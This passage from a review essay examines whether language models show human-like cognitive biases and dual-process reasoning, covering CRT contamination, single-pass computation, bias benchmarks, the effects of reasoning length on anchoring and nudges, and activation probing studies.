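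The remaining explanation is exposure to similar puzzles. In June 2023, Hagendorff and Fabi thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained the models specifically on such questions. In the version published that October, they thought it likely that ChatGPT had met enough CRT-like puzzles in training to answer them intuitively. The solved examples support this, because they show how few puzzles a model needs. The small drop in ChatGPT-4's performance when it had to answer at once also supports it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) points out that memorised answers would narrow the gap between direct answers and written reasoning, since a model can reproduce them without working them out. The test items were new, but a memorised formula would have worked just as well for ChatGPT-4.

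Comparing accuracy on easy and hard problems can help detect this kind of contamination, because real calculation should get less reliable as problems get harder. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), the newer model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of some well-known competition problems without written steps, and did no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones. Greenblatt took this as a sign of memorisation and switched to more obscure problems. The CRT puzzles are too similar in difficulty for this check.

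Exposure is the best explanation for the CRT results, but it is less convincing for the semantic illusions, which have no common formula. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski make the same distinction. We can't settle the question from what OpenAI has published about how it trained these models.

### The argument from architecture

Hagendorff and colleagues allow that a person who answers "10 cents" might have reached the error through careful but mistaken reasoning. A language model's intuitive errors, however, "can only stem from a system-1-like process", they write, because the model has no mechanism for deliberating internally. Kosinski put this more informally in an interview for *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), saying that the models have no "internal reasoning loops" and can only "intuit the next word".

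The argument is that a model produces each token in a single pass through its layers and cannot go over the problem again during that pass. On this view, it can deliberate only by writing text and rereading it, so any answer without written steps must come from something like System 1.

This conclusion applies to correct answers as much as to errors. When ChatGPT-4 gave the right answer without any steps, the authors credited it with "well developed intuitions", and they would have called a wrong answer intuitive too. The 200 questions do not test the claim, because no pattern of short answers could count against it, even if GPT-3 had solved every puzzle. The claim rests entirely on the description of the architecture.

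The description is accurate but incomplete, because a single pass can involve a good deal of computation. Hagendorff and Fabi, two of the three authors, later measured how much in *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025). They gave 18 models instructions such as to answer in a foreign language if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller, followed by an unrelated question. The model must compare the sums before it produces its first word, so it can't write out any steps. The 4,000 items covered social, spatial and other kinds of reasoning as well as arithmetic. GPT-4.5 chose the right language for about 75% of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 22%.

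The correct answer in the main test was always the foreign language, so a model might have learned to switch to a foreign language whenever a prompt mentioned one. That is unlikely to be a general explanation, because the models averaged 86.5% in a reversed version where English was correct. But English is also their default language, and Hagendorff and Fabi could not rule out shortcuts in some models.

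Later measurements support the same conclusion. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) reports that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, could answer without written reasoning about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. Some of the questions test recall, so the figure does not measure reasoning alone. Still, a person who spends three minutes on a problem with pencil and paper is not relying on a hunch. If a model can do comparable work without writing anything, the absence of written steps is a poor reason to classify its answer as System 1.

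The architecture may also change. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes models that carry out intermediate steps in internal states instead of words. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) warns against treating written reasoning as a direct simulation of human cognition. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski say that they use words such as "intuition" for convenience and do not mean to equate the models' reasoning with human cognition. Their argument now supports a narrower claim about 2023, that GPT-3 made fewer intuitive errors on these puzzles when it wrote out its steps and that ChatGPT hardly needed to write them out to avoid those errors.

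### Is the intuitive answer always a mistake?

Some psychologists object to calling these answers errors. They judge a way of thinking by its ecological rationality, or how well it suits the situations where people normally use it. Hagendorff and colleagues call the CRT and the semantic illusions a "hostile" environment because they are designed to mislead. People rarely ask trick questions in ordinary conversation, and someone who asks how many animals Moses took on the Ark probably wants to know about the animals. Checking every word of every question would make conversation slow and tiresome.

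In response to this objection, the authors ask whether language models should also go along with small mistakes. As a reason not to, they point out that false statements are already a major problem with language models and that correcting a faulty question helps limit them, but they leave the choice open. The June preprint adds that ChatGPT's and GPT-4's resistance to faulty questions is remarkable whichever behaviour one prefers.

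The objection is much stronger for the illusions than for the CRT. Answering "two" to the question about Moses may well give the person what they wanted, but 10 cents is not a helpful answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle on any reading. Among the illusions, overlooking a mistake about which city a church is in does little harm, but giving a date for when Germany won the Second World War would confirm a serious falsehood. A model could handle both by giving the likely intended answer and mentioning the mistake, as ChatGPT-4 did when it named Gaudí and added that the church is in Barcelona.

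## Tests of newer models and of longer reasoning

Newer models continue to do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). They still show other biases that psychologists first found in people, though some now run in the opposite direction. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce these biases.

### Mistakes that people don't make

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave twelve reasoning tasks to seven models that are now outdated, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The tasks included the Linda problem, the hospital problem and the card selection task. They asked every question ten times and called a mistake human-like only if it matched the bias the task was designed to reveal.

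GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes more often than any other model, in 21.7% of its answers, but it made other mistakes twice as often (44.1%). GPT-4 made human-like mistakes in 4.2% of its answers and other mistakes in 15.0%. Claude 2 had the highest share of human-like mistakes among its wrong answers, but even that was only 15 of 41. The other mistakes included wrong calculations, faulty logic and conclusions that contradicted the model's own explanation. In a version of the card task about postage, Google's Bard correctly explained why two letters had to be turned over, then answered that only one did.

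Three of the tasks also had versions that people find easier because the wording gives more context, but only one of these was easier for most of the models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models did better on the classic wording because it was probably in their training text.

These results look very different from the 80% rate of intuitive errors that GPT-3-davinci-003 had on CRT-style puzzles. The tasks may explain part of the gap, because one wrong subtraction gives the intuitive answer of "10 cents", whereas people and models can get a probability problem wrong in many ways. The same model could therefore make humanlike errors on one test and not on another.

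Training can also add biases. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Itzhak and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning (training a model on examples of instructions and suitable responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback improved models' performance but could introduce or strengthen three biases. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

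### Perfect CRT scores, uneven results elsewhere

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on a range of psychological tests. Three were reasoning models, trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. All six scored 100% on the CRT, while the human average from earlier research was 21%.

To check for contamination, the team changed names and numbers in the CRT and two other tests. GPT-4o's combined score stayed at 88%, and an older DeepSeek model's fell from 65% to 59%. GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised the answers, though it may have memorised the method.

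The same six models each scored 0%, 50% or 100% on a test of the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance events. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0%, while Qwen-32b, an ordinary model from Alibaba, scored 100%. The test was probably very short, since there were only three distinct scores, so the exact figures mean little. But a perfect CRT score doesn't guarantee good results on other tests of bias.

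*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested 45 models for eight biases. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, such as one about whether to fly after hearing of a plane crash. They filled in each template 25 ways, wrote every version at five levels of detail, and collected over 2.8 million responses. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to 57.3% for a tiny version of Qwen. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as well as o4-mini, at 17.9%.

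Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models were better at resisting framing, the influence of how a question presents its facts, but had no comparable advantage on other biases. Their scores also support a smaller advantage on prospect theory questions, which test whether a model is too reluctant to risk a loss. They compared six smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with ordinary Qwen or Llama models of the same size. All six did better on framing, by 2 to 46 percentage points, and on prospect theory questions, by smaller margins. The results for the other six biases were mixed.

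### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

Comparing different models is an indirect way to study the effect of reasoning, because the models usually differ in other ways too. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026), Obada Kraishan gave models the same questions while varying how much they could reason. If a chain of thought works like System 2, models should show less bias when they reason more.

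The test used 30 vignettes about managers' decisions, five for each of six biases. Every vignette had a control version and a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the second version added an irrelevant number, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it. The model answered by choosing an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale, and Kraishan calculated a bias score from its average choices:

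*s* = *k* × (*T* − *C*) / (*n* − 1)

Here *C* is the average choice in the control version, *T* is the average choice in the other version, and *n* is the number of options. The sign factor *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the same direction as the human shift.

For example, suppose a model's average choice on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without an anchor and 6.6 with a high one. With *k* = 1, the score is (6.6 − 5.0) / 10 = 0.16. If the anchor instead lowered the average to 3.4, the score would be −0.16. The size of the bias is 0.16 in both cases because the irrelevant number moved the average by the same amount.

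Kraishan tested seven models from four families, running each version of each vignette ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls. The reasoning models received limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens they used on average, which often had little to do with the limit:

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
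| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1's reasoning was equally short at every limit above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still reasoned when the limit was zero. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens the models used and compared DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with ordinary models from the same families.

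Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The average size of the bias was 0.031 higher with reasoning than without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so a large benefit on these vignettes is unlikely. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens.

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction, averaging 0.163, and it appeared in all seven models. Framing ran reliably in the opposite direction (−0.336). Loss aversion (−0.586), confirmation bias (−0.139) and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan, −0.070) also ran opposite to the human direction in every model, but with five vignettes each, the evidence was too weak to confirm these reversals. The availability bias, judging events as likelier when examples come easily to mind, was close to zero. The reversals are surprising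 because the vignettes' creators had found human-like biases in earlier models.

The loss aversion result also raises a problem with the score. Kraishan says that the two versions of a vignette differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the decision, so an ideal answer would not shift. But Kraishan also suggests that a model choosing the option with the highest average payoff would show the reversal. If so, a model that calculated better could look more biased. Loss aversion had the largest average shift of the six biases, so this could hide some benefit from reasoning in the overall comparison, though it doesn't affect the anchoring result.

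Kraishan got more promising results by telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Five vignettes per bias is a small sample, and the amount of reasoning varied little. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than about 800 tokens on any vignette, and even Qwen3 averaged no more than about 3,400. All seven models were also well behind the leading ones by the time the study appeared. The study is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning don't remove anchoring, but it doesn't show how a stronger model would perform with much more reasoning.

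### When the answer can be calculated

The CRT and anchoring results may differ because a CRT puzzle has an answer that a model can calculate and check, while an anchoring vignette does not. Writing out the steps of a CRT puzzle can therefore replace the tempting answer with the right one. Researchers detect anchoring bias only by comparing responses to two versions of a vignette, but the model is given one version at a time, so even long reasoning can fail to reveal that its estimate is too high.

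This distinction fits the scores from Knipper and colleagues well. The two biases on which all six models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did better were framing and prospect theory, and calculation helps to avoid the answers the researchers count as biased in both. Their framing example is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtraction shows that the first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time. Their prospect theory example offers either a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, although a cautious person could reasonably take the 100 coins.

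Knipper and colleagues found less framing bias in reasoning models, while Kraishan found no benefit. This may be because the two studies used the word "framing" for different things. The surgeon question has a right answer within a single prompt, whereas Kraishan measured a shift between two prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also compared Qwen-32b with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The second model scored higher on an abstract version of the card selection task (100% versus 33%) and on logical arguments with misleadingly believable or unbelievable conclusions (100% versus 50%), but lower on a test of the illusion of control (50% versus 100%). It also improved on at least one test that involves no calculation, which measured whether it considered itself less biased than others.

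*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared 1,521 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 507 from people. The models did better than people on a deductive task with explicit rules, but made human-like mistakes on tasks that invite mental shortcuts. Results varied between English, Hebrew and Russian, so a finding in one language may not hold in another.

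The best test of the distinction is to give the same models both kinds of task, as Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) did with six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They first asked the models to count letters in words. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning turned off and 99.3% with it set to high. Most of the gain came from made-up words, so memorised answers can't explain it.

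The same models then acted as shopping agents, using a web browser to choose one of two products in each of six categories. Some agents saw a nudge, a design feature that steers a choice without restricting it. Their page either preselected one product or labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction. The team varied which product the nudge favoured, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the favoured product about half the time.

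| Task | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counted letters correctly | 80.3% | 99.3% |
| Chose the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product with the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated errors on the counting task but left both nudges very effective. Halimeh and colleagues explain the opposite effects of reasoning on the nudges in dual-process terms, with preselection working automatically and the label working only if the agent thinks about it. A simpler explanation is that the label contains useful information. If two cartons of milk look equally good, it is reasonable to choose the one that customers prefer.

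Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception to the averages. It chose the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so reasoning removed the effect even though there was nothing to calculate. This may be because the agent could compare the two products directly, while a model with an anchored estimate has nothing to compare it with. A calculable answer makes reasoning more likely to help, but isn't necessary.

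### Writing new puzzles

The ability to solve a CRT puzzle also differs from the ability to identify what makes one work. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to produce new CRT items, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one. The items could not copy published CRT items. The models invented items in half of the sessions and looked for existing trick questions from outside the CRT in the other half.

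Only 59 of the first 256 items (23%) were valid. The models then explained what was wrong with their failed items, wrote advice for themselves and tried again. This raised the pass rate to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as before. About 75% would be expected by chance, so the excess is real but modest. Simply trying again worked about as well as following most kinds of self-written advice, and reasoning models improved no more than the others.

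In one session, o4-mini chose the lily-pad puzzle and wrongly stated that it was not part of the CRT. On the second attempt, it submitted the same puzzle again with a defense of it. Its reasoning included the rule against copying but did not apply it correctly.

The low pass rate partly reflects strict marking. Three language models judged each item, and a single objection meant rejection. When people checked a sample, their verdicts agreed only moderately with the models'. Weatherhead and colleagues also give no results for people attempting the same task, and inventing a good trick question is hard. The repeated faults are more informative than the pass rate because they show that a model can write a plausible criticism of its own work without correcting the problem.

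### Looking inside the models

All of these studies infer how a model reached an answer from what it wrote or chose. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also examined activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers called probes on activations from two ordinary models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to identify which of two kinds of prompt the model had read.

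In the first attempt, the probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy, but only because one kind contained an extra instruction to think carefully. The team then added guidance to both kinds, telling the model in one that a mental shortcut was useful and in the other that it was unreliable. The probes still distinguished them with 97.8% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues show that the models' activations differ depending on whether a prompt recommends a shortcut or warns against it. They conclude that the models represent biases internally, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Any model that can follow instructions should show this difference, and it doesn't establish whether the model uses the shortcut when the prompt doesn't mention it.

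The team also tried to reduce bias by changing the activations directly. They calculated the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering. This reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%, but changing the activations in random directions also reduced bias, and the calculated directions did only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the models in general, so it is not strong evidence that the difference helps cause the bias. When the team targeted biases in judgement, Qwen's scores on unrelated benchmarks fell by an average of 19 percentage points.

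So far, this work adds little to what the models' answers already show. A more informative experiment would compare a model's activations when it gives biased and unbiased answers to the same question, with no advice about shortcuts in the prompt. It would also need to include reasoning models, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.
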